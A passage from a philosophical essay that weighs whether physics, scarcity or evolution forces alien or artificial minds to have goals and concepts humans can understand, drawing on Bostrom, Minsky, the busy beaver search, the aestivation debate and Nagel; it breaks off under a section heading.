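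However, we cannot derive the other numbers we need from ignorance. We would have to decide which outcomes to count, how far apart their utilities are, and how much the agent would give up to gather resources. In the simple choice between left and right, changing any one of these was enough to change the prediction.

### Predicting the agent at the star

According to step 4, agents act to meet their needs. Convergence can support only the claim that they probably do, because in any choice some possible goals favour the opposite act.

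The prediction is safest when the agent gives up almost nothing to get the extra resources, its goals extend far into the future, and it has something left to achieve. If we know that the agent at the star meets all three conditions and can build another collector from scrap, we can be fairly confident that it will. We could be much less confident if building the collector meant dismantling a moon, because the agent might want to keep the moon intact.

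Estimates of scale are even less secure. Bostrom expects an agent with no rivals, and with any of an extremely wide range of final goals, to spread in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers who accepted his prediction would look for whole galaxies of dimmed stars, but those who shared Lane's doubt that a civilisation would want ever more energy might not look for any.

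## What physics leaves open about final goals

Energy and matter are useful for so many final goals that we can infer little about an agent's final goal from its interest in them. Defenders of the strong conclusion, that no agent's goals can be wholly alien, would therefore also have to show that physical law rules out final goals unlike ours. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it rules out hardly any, since more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

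### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent that searches for the best plan needs a way to score plans, but it can run the same search with any scoring rule. A route planner can find the shortest road, the cheapest, or the one that passes the most churches, depending on which quantity it adds up. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. One such agent would be an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

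Nick Bostrom thinks our intuitions about how much minds can differ mislead us because we judge by the differences between people. The brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the comedian, had the same layers and types of neuron. Among all possible minds, the two would be close neighbours, even though they seem about as unlike as two people can be.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that every combination is equally likely, or that a superintelligent system with any chosen goal would be easy to build. But the strong conclusion is also about what is possible, so one possible sand counter would refute it, provided we set aside the instrumental goals that the sand counter shares with us.

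### Goals that an agent cannot hold

Bostrom allows for some exceptions, which he calls weak constraints. A very simple system could not store a very complex goal. A goal may also have to be connected to how the agent makes decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Cannon (2012) replies in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* that at least two of these constraints are strong. For any given agent, countless goals are too complex to hold, and countless others would undermine it if it pursued them.

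Physics limits which preferences an agent can store in memory. Suppose an agent describes the world by answering 140 yes-or-no questions. There are about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> possible sets of answers, and listing them all in an arbitrary order of preference would take about 1.9 × 10<sup>44</sup> bits. By the Bekenstein bound, a kilogram of matter within a radius of ten centimetres can hold at most 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Some rankings can be stated briefly, such as "the more yeses the better", but there are far too few short descriptions to cover most rankings. An agent of that size therefore cannot store the vast majority of conceivable rankings.

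The remaining rankings have short descriptions, but they need not resemble human goals. "As many paperclips as possible" fits on one line, whereas nobody has managed to write down everything people value. Bostrom expects it would be easier to build an AI system with such a simple goal than one with human-like values. He also points out that an agent might delete part of its own goals if that part took too many resources to store and would seldom make a difference.

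The requirement that a goal be connected to decisions is easier to meet. A cleaning robot with a treatise on ethics in its memory does not have the treatise's goals if its software never reads the file. But an agent can act on a goal even if it cannot measure its success exactly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. An agent could still want its computer to contain only programs that never stop. It could run them all, delete any that stopped, and look for endless loops in the rest. It would never be sure that it had finished, but the goal would still guide its actions.

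Cannon extends the example of the mind that wants to be stupid to agents that undermine themselves by changing their surroundings. He says that no such agent can perpetuate itself as it is. That limits how long an agent can keep such a goal, but it does not prevent the agent from having it. The agent may also keep the goal for a long time. For example, an agent that wanted no intelligence anywhere in the galaxy, including its own, would have to stay intelligent until it had eliminated all the rest.

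As Cannon says, these constraints rule out countless goals. But they support the strong conclusion only if they rule out the alien ones in particular, and they allow an alien goal like counting sand, which takes little memory and does the agent no harm.

### Wanting the impossible

An agent can have a goal that it cannot achieve. Inventors pursued perpetual motion for centuries, and in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would examine no more of their proposals. None of the machines could work, because perpetual motion would violate the laws of thermodynamics. The inventors could still want to build one, because the brain processes involved in wanting and planning it obeyed those laws.

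An agent whose only final goal is to build a perpetual motion machine, and who is certain that this is impossible, has no reason to prefer one plan to another, because it gives every plan zero chance of success. If it instead thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the physics is wrong, it has reason to devote all its resources to looking for the mistake. Physical law can therefore stop a goal from influencing an agent's behaviour, but only if the agent is certain of the law.

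### Ranking the outcomes that remain

An agent can rank ten conceivable outcomes from best to worst, with no ties, in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If physicists then establish that three of the outcomes are impossible, the agent can still rank the other seven in 7! = 5,040 ways.

Each of those 5,040 orders appears in 720 of the original rankings, which differ only in where they place the three impossible outcomes. So although physics rules out three outcomes, every order of the other seven remains possible and equally common. For any two of the seven, exactly half of the rankings still put the first above the second.

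Physics could constrain final goals further only by leaving the agent with almost nothing to choose between. If the universe will end in the same uniform state whatever anyone does, an agent that cares only about that state has no decisions to make, but an agent that cares about anything earlier still does.

Physics can rank outcomes by how much energy they take, but an agent's preferences need not follow that ranking. Building a pyramid takes more energy than leaving the stone in the quarry. As Gallow pointed out, energy use counts against an outcome only if the agent wants to avoid it, and an agent that wanted to burn as much fuel as possible would count the extra energy in the pyramid's favour.

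In one sense, physics settles what an agent wants, since its goals presumably depend on how its matter is arranged. But that arrangement depends on the agent's history as well as on physical laws. Arendt and Hill were subject to the same laws, and nobody could have predicted from those laws which of them would write *The Human Condition*.

### Physical theories of intelligence

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence in physical terms. Two recent attempts, both unreviewed preprints, take the agent's goal as an input rather than deriving it from thermodynamics. If goals could be derived that way, something would be wrong with the reasoning about the ten outcomes.

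Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency:

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}.$$

The measure divides the work an agent brings about in its surroundings, beyond what would have happened if it had stayed passive, by the information it irreversibly processes along the way. It counts every effect, whether or not the agent wanted it. Someone who opened a dam by pressing a button would get the same very high score whether they meant to press it or leaned on it by accident.

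Fagan therefore adds a second measure, which counts only the work that is relevant to a goal *G*. A projection operator π<sub>*G*</sub>, which is a kind of mathematical filter, picks out the relevant part:

$$\chi_{\text{goal}} = \frac{\langle \pi_G(W_{\text{causal}})\rangle}{I_{\text{irr}}}.$$

Fagan's theory does not determine an agent's goals, which he calls "externally specified". A farmer who opened a dam to water the fields and a vandal who opened it to ruin them would require different filters for the same flood.

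In one of his simulations, a set of oscillators and a digital counter each had to identify which of several frequencies was present in a signal. Both were always right, but the oscillators were about a thousand times more efficient by his measure, because the counter had to keep resetting its register. The correct answers counted as useful work only because he had set that task. If the goal had been to name a wrong frequency, the same runs would have scored zero.

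Fagan claims that physics biases intelligent systems towards preserving themselves. A system that lets its internal structure decay must rebuild it to continue its task, which lowers its efficiency in the long run. To infer a bias from this, he relies on the conjecture that there is a general physical drive towards maximum throughput, and he admits that this conjecture still needs a rigorous proof. Without it, he has shown only that decay is inefficient for a system that continues with the same task. Even if he is right, the bias would protect whatever structure a system happened to have, including the structure behind a strange goal such as counting sand.

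In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026), the founder of an AI tools company, objects that Fagan measures an agent's effects on the world rather than the quality of its knowledge. He proposes counting only information about features of the world that matter to the system's survival or goal, and dividing the gain in that information by the energy the system dissipates while learning. He writes that the criterion for what matters is "not something derived from physics alone".

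Altering his own example shows how much depends on that criterion. Each situation contains two random bits. The first determines which action will keep an agent going, and the second is irrelevant. One agent learns the first bit, another learns both, and a third learns only the second. Djordjevic estimates that eight rounds of training require at least 16, 24 and 16 times the Landauer bound respectively. Their efficiencies are therefore 1/16, 1/24 and 0.

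Now suppose that only the second bit matters. The agent that learned only that bit scores 1/16, and the agent that learned only the first scores 0. Each agent still stores the same information and uses the same amount of energy as before.

Two preprints are not enough to prove that no physical theory will ever yield a goal, but more ambitious attempts have had the same difficulty deriving one. Friston's principle leaves an agent's preferences to be specified by its model of the world, and Berezin included the wish for maximum freedom in his definition of an agent.

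### Waiting for a colder universe

Once an agent has a goal, physics can do much to determine how best to pursue it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a civilisation that wants to carry out as much computation as possible. The Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, so a joule allows more erasures where it is colder. As the universe expands, its background radiation is cooling from today's 2.7 K towards a minimum of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K, which it will reach in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then would allow 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures. On this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass into energy then could power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

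Such a civilisation might gather resources, shut almost everything down and wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason why we see no aliens. In practice the gain would be smaller. Close to the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 10<sup>17</sup> years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. It would be more realistic to start when the universe has cooled to 10<sup>−8</sup> K, about 270 billion years from now, for a gain of a few hundred million times.

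Whether an agent that values computation should wait also depends on how it discounts the future. A gain of 10<sup>30</sup> over 1.4 trillion years amounts to one doubling about every 14 billion years. An agent that discounts by calendar time, and halves the value of future things more often than that, would do better to compute now. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mind able to pause itself might count only the time it experiences, so the wait would seem to take no time. These two agents would behave differently for more than a trillion years, even though they know the same physics.

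Other goals would also give an agent reason not to wait. An agent that wanted to watch bright blue stars would miss them if it slept, because they burn out quickly and the gas for making new ones will run out. One that wanted to stay in touch with distant clusters of galaxies would lose them to the expansion of the universe after about 120 billion years. An agent that wanted a proof of a particular theorem might get it right away. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that information processing is a good measure of how much value a civilisation can create. They concede that if something could turn energy into value without computing, the temperature would no longer matter.

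In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply that even a civilisation devoted to computation has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. The energy needed to erase a bit depends on the background temperature only if the entropy has to go into the background radiation. At present the universe contains many systems that are out of equilibrium with one another and can absorb the entropy instead. The resource an agent uses up is negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, whenever it is done.

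Take two insulated blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder block, until both blocks reach 250 K. By then their total entropy has risen by

$$\Delta S = 1000 \,\ln\frac{250^2}{400 \times 100} \approx 446 \text{ joules per kelvin}.$$

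Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives about 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> erased bits. The calculation does not use the temperature of the background radiation, so an agent that kept the blocks insulated for a trillion years would get the same number.

The one exception is when all the matter within reach has settled at a single temperature. The only temperature difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the cooling background, so the civilisation benefits from waiting while that difference grows. Even then, it could enclose some of the radiation in an insulated box and use it as another reservoir. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all accessible matter and used it up. Until then it has reason to seize as much as it can, which would make it hard to stay hidden. They caution that both arguments use a simplified picture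 of the background radiation, and that a more realistic cosmology might overturn either one.

Their reply seems right for the universe as it is now, with hot stars in a cold sky. It changes what we should expect a computing civilisation to do, but both groups assumed the civilisation's goal. Bennett and colleagues note that the same reasoning would apply if the aim were to arrange matter into works of art the size of galaxies. They even hope that a civilisation bent on using up the universe would keep a few stars shining as public art. Its members could use thermodynamics to work out how many erasures they would give up by keeping those stars, but they would need some other basis for deciding whether the stars were worth it.

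Sandberg and colleagues ask whether physics might limit how much value a kilogram of matter could embody, just as it limits how much information a kilogram can hold. Calculating such a limit requires first deciding what counts as value, so an art lover and a civilisation that cared only about computation would calculate different limits for the same kilogram.

### The objection from moral facts

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Suppose that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these moral facts, and that nobody could fully understand them without being moved to act on them. Once the sand counter became intelligent enough, it would then stop counting, or at least do something else as well. Very intelligent minds would share some final goals wherever they came from, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

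One of Bostrom's answers draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every moral fact and go on counting sand. But Bostrom thinks the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

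Bostrom also discusses a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his thesis requires only that an intelligent agent could have the preference. The man could still be a superb planner who scheduled all his dental work for Tuesdays, even though he would regret it when each Tuesday came.

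A moral realist can object that Bostrom reaches his conclusion too easily by defining intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning. On this view, an agent that cannot see why suffering is bad has failed to understand something, and is in a fuller sense less intelligent than it might be. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it leaves open whether an agent could surround a star with collectors without understanding why suffering matters. To rule that out, the realist would have to show that no agent can plan so well without moral insight. The existence of skilful people with terrible aims suggests otherwise, though a realist could reply that none of them was intelligent enough for the argument to apply.

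If the realists are right, the strong conclusion may hold for very intelligent agents after all, but nothing in this dispute depends on the laws of physics.

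## Whether scarcity and evolution lead minds to the same ideas

Even if physical law leaves an agent's final goals open, it might influence how the agent thinks. Every agent has limited space, time and materials, and perhaps only a few ways of thinking make good use of them. If so, aliens would share some of our basic ideas, which would support step 5 of the argument from physical needs, the claim that humans can understand what agents do to meet their needs.

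### Minsky's two arguments

In his 1985 essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicts that we will be able to converse with aliens if they want to cooperate, because they will think much as we do. Though he states his arguments boldly, he admits at the start that they are "very weak".

Minsky's economics argument is that a mind's power depends on how well it manages its resources. It needs the idea of a thing to manage space and the materials in it, and the idea of a goal to manage its time, so that it can decide what to do and think about. Minsky concludes that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and must have some way of remembering the procedures it works out for reaching those goals.

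Minsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard new problems quickly. Corals build on a larger scale than the pyramid builders did, but they can't switch to other kinds of problems. Evolution took about a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. Minsky thinks no creature could work that fast without breaking hard problems into easier ones, describing things by their parts, remembering similar problems and planning before filling in the details.

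Minsky finds the same habits in human grammar. Nouns stand for objects and verbs for changes, and speakers supply a cause even where there is none, like the "it" in "it soon will start to rain". A clause can also sit inside another, just as a mind can treat a whole earlier thought as one object and think about that. He argues that a creature without this ability could not have general intelligence, however good it was at particular tasks.

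Minsky's second argument is that some ideas, such as those of arithmetic, have no simple rivals. According to his sparseness principle, when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two tend to be identical. He reasons that there are very few short sets of rules, though each can have an enormous number of consequences. For example, there are only 1,024 ten-bit rules, but about 10<sup>301</sup> possible lists of a thousand yes-or-no facts. If each rule generates one list, ten-bit rules generate almost none of the possible lists. If the 1,024 lists were scattered at random among the others, even the two most alike would probably differ on more than 400 facts. Changing a single fact in one of them would therefore almost certainly produce a list that no ten-bit rule could generate.

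### A few thousand small machines

Minsky also had some experimental evidence. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a very simple imaginary computer. Its head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a symbol. At every step the machine is in one of a few states. Its rules determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol under the head. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list every possible machine, starting with the smallest, and see what each one did.

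They ran a few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps. All the rest made a string of symbols longer, one symbol at a time, for ever. Minsky saw this as a kind of counting and called these A-machines. He expected that some much larger machines would be "B-machines", which would do something similar but not identical. He thought any evolving intelligence would arrive at our arithmetic, because a growing mind would find many A-machines before it found a B-machine.

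### 181 million more

In 2024 an online group completed a far larger search, for the fifth busy beaver number. This is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take, from a blank tape, before it stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the group proved that the number is 47,176,870.

Such a machine has about 16.7 trillion possible sets of rules, but many differ only in the names of the states, or in rules that the machine never uses. The group therefore started from a machine with no rules and added one only when the running machine needed it. This left 181,385,789 machines. They had to establish whether each one ever stops, and they had a computer program check every step of the proof.

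The results partly agree with Minsky's. About 48 million of the machines stop, and another 127 million fall into simple loops, most of which repeat one pattern while drifting along the tape. The remaining 6 million or so make up about 3.3 per cent of the total. Many of these count, but in many different ways. Some count in base 2, base 3 or even base 3/2. Others use the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Such a machine writes 17 as 100101, because 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. Some machines run two counters, one at each end of the tape.

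Others don't seem to count at all, and their tapes form fractals or double helices when plotted over time. All the general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a loop of some 8.5 billion steps. Blanchard and colleagues compare such machines to deep-sea life, since nobody designed them and people found them only by exploring.

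So the interesting five-state machines don't all do the same thing. Minsky could reply that he expected variety to appear later, and there is some support for this. By the group's count, there are 5,417 three-state machines, which is about the size of his sample, and 858,909 four-state machines. Someone who worked up from the smallest would see many simple machines before the more exotic ones. He could add that a Fibonacci counter and a binary counter list the same whole numbers in different notation, so two aliens who used them would agree about which numbers are prime.

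But a mind that can surround a star with collectors must contain processes far larger than any of these, and the variety increases with every extra state. Some six-state machines already raise problems that Blanchard and colleagues expect to be extremely hard. One such machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8. At each step it multiplies an even number by 3/2, or triples an odd number, subtracts 1 and halves the result, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The group estimates the chance of this at less than one in 10<sup>200,000,000</sup>, but they could not prove that it never happens. Evolution also modifies whatever already exists, so a lineage could find a complicated process without first trying all the simple ones.

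Counting may also come easily to Turing machines because their tape is divided into separate cells and they run in separate steps. Other physical systems can do without counting. In Fagan's simulation, a set of oscillators identified a signal's frequency as reliably as a digital counter did. None of these enumerations tests Minsky's claims about objects, causes and goals, since a machine with a blank tape has nothing around it to perceive or manage. He discusses only arithmetic in detail and says he suspects the other ideas are similar.

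### Trying to bend arithmetic

As a schoolboy, Minsky tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of just plus and minus. He spent days on multiplication tables, but each attempt either made one equal to two or had no signs. He later learned that complex numbers have, in effect, four signs, and decided that a three-signed arithmetic doesn't exist.

Minsky also asks the reader to imagine arithmetic without the number 4. If 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Making the whole system consistent again only gives the old numbers new names. If, instead, 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must be zero, and 4 + 5 = 3. He says such systems have some use in abstract mathematics but none for keeping track of real things.

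Arithmetic has more close relatives than he allows. One can build three-signed numbers from three directions 120 degrees apart. One step in each direction leads back to zero, and multiplying two numbers adds their angles. Mathematicians call the whole-number version the Eisenstein integers, and they have three signs in the same sense that complex numbers have four. People track hours and weekdays with arithmetic that goes round in a circle. Making 139 equal to 145 forces 6 to be zero only if one can always subtract. Without subtraction, a consistent system can agree with ours up to 138 and then go round in a circle of six. A simpler relative is "one, two, many", in which many plus one is still many. A creature that never had to deal with large collections might need nothing more.

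However, anyone who knows ordinary arithmetic can learn each of these systems from a few sentences. Minsky's conclusion that we could talk to aliens about numbers is therefore more secure than his claim that no other system closely resembles arithmetic.

### Whole scenes and separate things

Minsky argues that it would be too inefficient for aliens to perceive a scene as a single flowing whole, without dividing it into objects. Fifty features can combine in about 10<sup>15</sup> ways, so a creature that remembered only entire scenes would almost never see the same one twice and could not learn from experience. Minsky makes a similar complaint about holograms, which some people had proposed as a model of memory. With a hologram it is easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but very hard to check whether two parts of a picture are related in a particular way. A brain that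 divides a scene into objects can use all its machinery on each part in turn.

This conclusion resembles the one Li tried to draw from the Landauer bound, but it is more plausible because it depends on the resources that learning requires, not on the tiny minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The argument shows that a mind with limited resources must group features somehow, but not that every mind must group them as we do. Even ten features can be split into groups in 115,975 ways. The useful groups are those whose features tend to change together, and which of these a creature notices depends on its senses and surroundings. A creature that lived in fast water might think of each eddy as an object and ignore the stones that caused it.

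Minsky himself adds that his arguments may hold only for "relatively early stages of mental evolution", in which beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. When an imaginary critic suggests that aliens may have evolved so far that we can't understand their concerns, he agrees that communication might then be impossible. He thinks we might have no sympathy with what such beings thought important, but hopes we could still communicate with whatever parts of their minds kept track of space and time.

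With this concession he gives up, for the most advanced minds, the strong conclusion that no agent's goals can be wholly alien. The agent at the dimmed star evidently controls much of the physical world. But it might have left that work to an old, simple part of itself, as we breathe without thinking, while the rest of its mind did something else. We would then understand the part that ran the collectors, but perhaps not the rest.

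### Evolution on other planets

Minsky's prediction depends on minds that develop by trying simple ideas first. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues for common ground more directly, from how living things come to exist. He says that complex life can't appear all at once by chance, so some process must build up complexity. The only known process is natural selection, in which some forms persist and others drop out, and nobody has proposed a workable alternative. Even if there were one, he adds, selection would occur wherever creatures vary, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer offspring because of them, so most planets with life would probably have life that evolved this way.

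Selection is more specific than the persistence filter, which favours anything that lasts, because it requires inheritance. It can also be surprisingly fast. Suppose that creatures with some trait leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as those without it. If a fraction *p*<sub>0</sub> of the population has the trait at the start, then after *n* generations the fraction *p*<sub>*n*</sub> satisfies

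$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = (1+s)^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A trait that gives a 1 per cent advantage and begins in one creature in a million reaches half the population in about 1,400 generations. The calculation is the same whether or not the creatures are made of carbon. Kershenbaum likewise says that selection does not depend on biochemistry and occurs even in artificial life forms.

He also thinks there are few good solutions to the problems that animals face. An animal can move through the air by jumping like a cricket, getting lift from a wing, floating like a balloon or pushing itself along with a jet, and there are few other ways, so he expects wings on other planets. He is sceptical about the intelligent gas cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, because it is hard to see what less intelligent cloud it could have evolved from, or why intelligence would have helped a cloud drifting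 in space to leave more descendants. On Earth, animals became intelligent because they had to find food, survive and reproduce, and perhaps also keep track of alliances and favours. If that is true elsewhere, we would recognise a good deal of what evolved aliens do.

Skeptic's *Family Resemblance* extends the argument to species with technology. Animals that move in one direction benefit from having their senses and brain at the front. A species that makes tools needs limbs capable of fine control, and a way to teach so that each generation doesn't have to start again. It also needs a concentrated source of energy. Dolphins are clever, but they can't keep a fire burning or smelt metal under water.

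These similarities concern bodies and methods more than goals. Selection favours whatever increases the number of offspring, but creatures can have offspring while wanting something else. Humans like sweet things because ancestors who liked them ate more energy-rich food, yet people now make sweeteners with almost no energy and consume them for the taste. An alien's tastes might be just as closely connected to its ancestors' needs and still seem bizarre to us, because we wouldn't know what those ancestors had lived on.

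### One biosphere

Astronomers can check that the laws of physics hold in distant galaxies, but biologists have seen evolution on only one planet. Kershenbaum admits that being unable to think of an alternative is an uncomfortable reason to accept natural selection as universal. Animals on Earth have often evolved similar solutions separately, which is some evidence that good solutions are few. But those animals share an ancestor, a planet and a chemistry, so their evolution was not fully independent.

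The evidence is weakest for technological intelligence, the kind that matters most here. It has appeared once on Earth, after about 3.5 billion years of life, and nobody can tell from a single case which of its features were inevitable. Skeptic accepts that the sample is too small, and claims only that physical and ecological limits make some designs more likely than others. If we can detect only aliens with technology like ours, we will also tend to overestimate how much aliens in general resemble us. Kershenbaum points out that whole planets could be full of creatures like dolphins, and we would never hear from them because they don't build radio telescopes.

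### Minds that nobody selected

Natural selection applies directly only to agents that evolved. Some writers divide the limits on possible agents into three kinds. First, any agent must stay distinct from its surroundings while exchanging matter and information with them. Second, selection shapes agents that belong to a reproducing population. Third, agents that can reason do better when they follow the rules of logic, arithmetic and probability, which are the same everywhere.

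When agents arise from lifeless matter, these limits must apply in that order. Stable things must exist before selection can act on them, and selection must produce a reasoner before anyone can reason well or badly. Once reasoners exist, however, they can build other agents directly. A designed agent must still hold together and will still get wrong answers if it adds badly, but it need not have had ancestors that competed for food.

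The paperclip maximiser is an agent of this kind. Kershenbaum's argument might tell us something about its builders, who presumably evolved. If they succeeded in making a useful tool, we could learn about the tool by studying what they needed. If they made a mistake, the result might have a goal that no evolved creature would ever have had. The agent at the star might be descended from living things or built by such beings, so we could not assume that selection had given it a concern for food, rivals or offspring.

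### The cost of a beacon

A limit that applied to evolved and designed agents alike would be more useful to defenders of step 5. The physicist brothers James and Gregory Benford suggest that cost is such a limit. They consider what kind of radio beacon an alien civilisation would build to attract attention. They object to what they call the Altruistic Alien argument, which holds that rich and kindly aliens would send us a signal that is easy to detect, whatever the expense. Even a civilisation with robot workers has a finite number of them, and any that work on a beacon can't do something else. Labour would be worth nothing only if it were unlimited, and even robots that copy themselves use energy and materials.

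A beam one degree wide covers about one part in 52,500 of the sky, so a beacon that shone equally brightly in every direction would need some 52,500 times as much power. A thrifty builder might sweep the narrow beam around like a lighthouse, and each listener would receive a short pulse at intervals. The Benfords expect that beacons might resemble pulsars, which are natural sources of regular pulses, but would differ from them in some deliberate way, such as by varying the interval between pulses.

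They also argue that if aliens with abundant resources could easily build bright beacons, we ought to have seen one. A reader commented on the post that this is a bad test, since there may be no aliens, or they may not want to talk. Another pointed out that competitors sometimes waste resources on purpose to impress rivals, as with the peacock's tail or the pyramids. A civilisation that did this would have a reason to build the brighter beacon because it takes more resources.

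The Benfords are right that agents with finite resources have to choose. But, as Gallow argued about resources in general, what a civilisation gives up to build a beacon depends on what else it wants. Suppose it has a thousand robots and a beacon would occupy fifty of them. If its other projects need only nine hundred, it can build the beacon without giving up any of them. Comparing the resources needed for two beacon designs can help us choose between them once we know that the aliens want a beacon and would rather use fewer resources.

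### Different questions about the same universe

Opponents of Minsky doubt that living in the same universe is enough to give two minds the same ideas about it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose essay "Extraterrestrial Science" appeared in the same 1985 book as Minsky's, describes science as a transaction between nature and those who investigate it. On this view, even if nature is the same everywhere, investigators with different bodies, senses and societies would develop different science. Aliens might answer questions we have never thought to ask. Creatures in a dark ocean under miles of ice, for example, might know a great deal about currents and have no astronomy.

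Rescher concludes that we could no more gain access to such a science from our own position than we could to the science of the remote future. But a science that is out of reach from our present position can still be explicable. A medieval scholar could not have understood quantum mechanics with the knowledge of his time, but students now learn it in a few years.

The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner raise similar doubts in their 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* On the podcast Mindscape, Whiteson discusses Minsky's experiment with Turing machines and suggests that counting seems basic to us partly because we have separate bodies. Beings that flowed into one another might not find whole numbers natural, and might develop a different mathematics and physics. This is a fair doubt about which ideas would come first, but it is less clear that such beings would never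 count, because counting could still be useful to them if they lived with tides or seasons.

Whiteson also showed some graduate students the plaque that the Pioneer spacecraft carried, which uses a diagram of a hydrogen atom to define units of length and time. They had not seen it before, and after an hour they had made no progress in decoding it. This is good evidence that messages are hard to decode without a shared context, but it gives little reason to think that aliens would have different ideas, because the students shared the designers' language, physics and species. Rothstein similarly expected that we would often fail to communicate with beings whose concerns we could understand in principle.

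Whiteson and Warner ask in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* whether technologically advanced aliens would do science. People brewed beer long before they knew about yeast, and a patient species might get much further by trial and error. If the agent at the star had developed its collectors that way, it might have no concept of entropy, and human physicists could explain better than the agent why the collectors worked. Step 5 would still hold even if the agent didn't think about its action as we do, since the step requires only that humans understand the action.

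### Shared concepts and shared goals

Even if Minsky is right that every intelligent agent has the concepts of number, object, cause and goal, it doesn't follow that they all have the same goals. Two chess players share every concept in the game, but each wants the other to lose. An agent needs concepts to represent the outcomes it might bring about, but those concepts don't determine which outcomes it prefers.

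Shared concepts would let an alien tell us any goal it could express in terms of numbers and objects, as Bostrom's sand counter could. We would know exactly what it wanted and still find the goal strange. The alien might also have concepts that we lack. Astronomers and the agent that shuts its collectors every ninth day could agree on the number nine, the length of the day and the amount of power lost, but the astronomers might still have no idea why it shuts them.

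## Whether some minds lie beyond human understanding

An opaque mind is one whose reasons no human could follow, however much evidence and time they had. If such minds are possible, they are the main challenge to step 5, the claim that humans can understand what agents do to meet their needs. Some people think another mind might use concepts that ours cannot form. Others think its reasons might just be too long or complicated for us. Extra time would help us follow a long reason, but not one that depended on a concept we lacked.

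### What it is like to be a bat

Nagel (1974) says in *What is it like to be a bat?* that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, from which they can tell size, shape, distance, motion and texture about as well as we can by sight. No human sense works like this. You can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in your mouth at dusk, but that tells you only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thinks we cannot work that out by adding to or subtracting from our own experience, so we can form only a schematic idea of what it is like.

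That schematic idea includes most of what we need to explain a bat's behaviour. Nagel believes that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. When a bat swerves towards a moth, we can say that it is hungry and the moth is food, without knowing how the moth's echo feels to the bat. Nagel also doubts that being conscious affects how an organism behaves. His argument therefore leaves us able to explain nearly all of the bat's reasons for acting, even though much of its inner life remains unknown to us.

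The gap would matter more if an agent's final goal were an experience. Suppose the agent at the star runs its collectors to give itself a sensation that no human could have. We could state this goal and use it to predict what the agent would do, but we could not see what was good about the sensation. Someone born without a sense of smell is in much the same position with perfume. She can understand that her friend buys it because he enjoys it. I think the agent's behaviour would still count as explicable, though only just.

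Nagel also thinks some facts might remain out of reach even if our species lasted for ever, because our minds cannot work with the necessary concepts. Humans might have missed other facts only through bad luck. For example, there would have been infinite numbers of different sizes even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. Nagel's broader claim about facts we could never grasp is more useful to people who believe in opaque minds, since a reason that depended on such a fact would be opaque. His only examples are facts about experience, however, and he allows that we might partly understand even these. He suggests that someone who knew what it was like to detect objects by clicking their tongue or tapping a cane, as some blind people do, might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly.

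### Concepts that a mind cannot form

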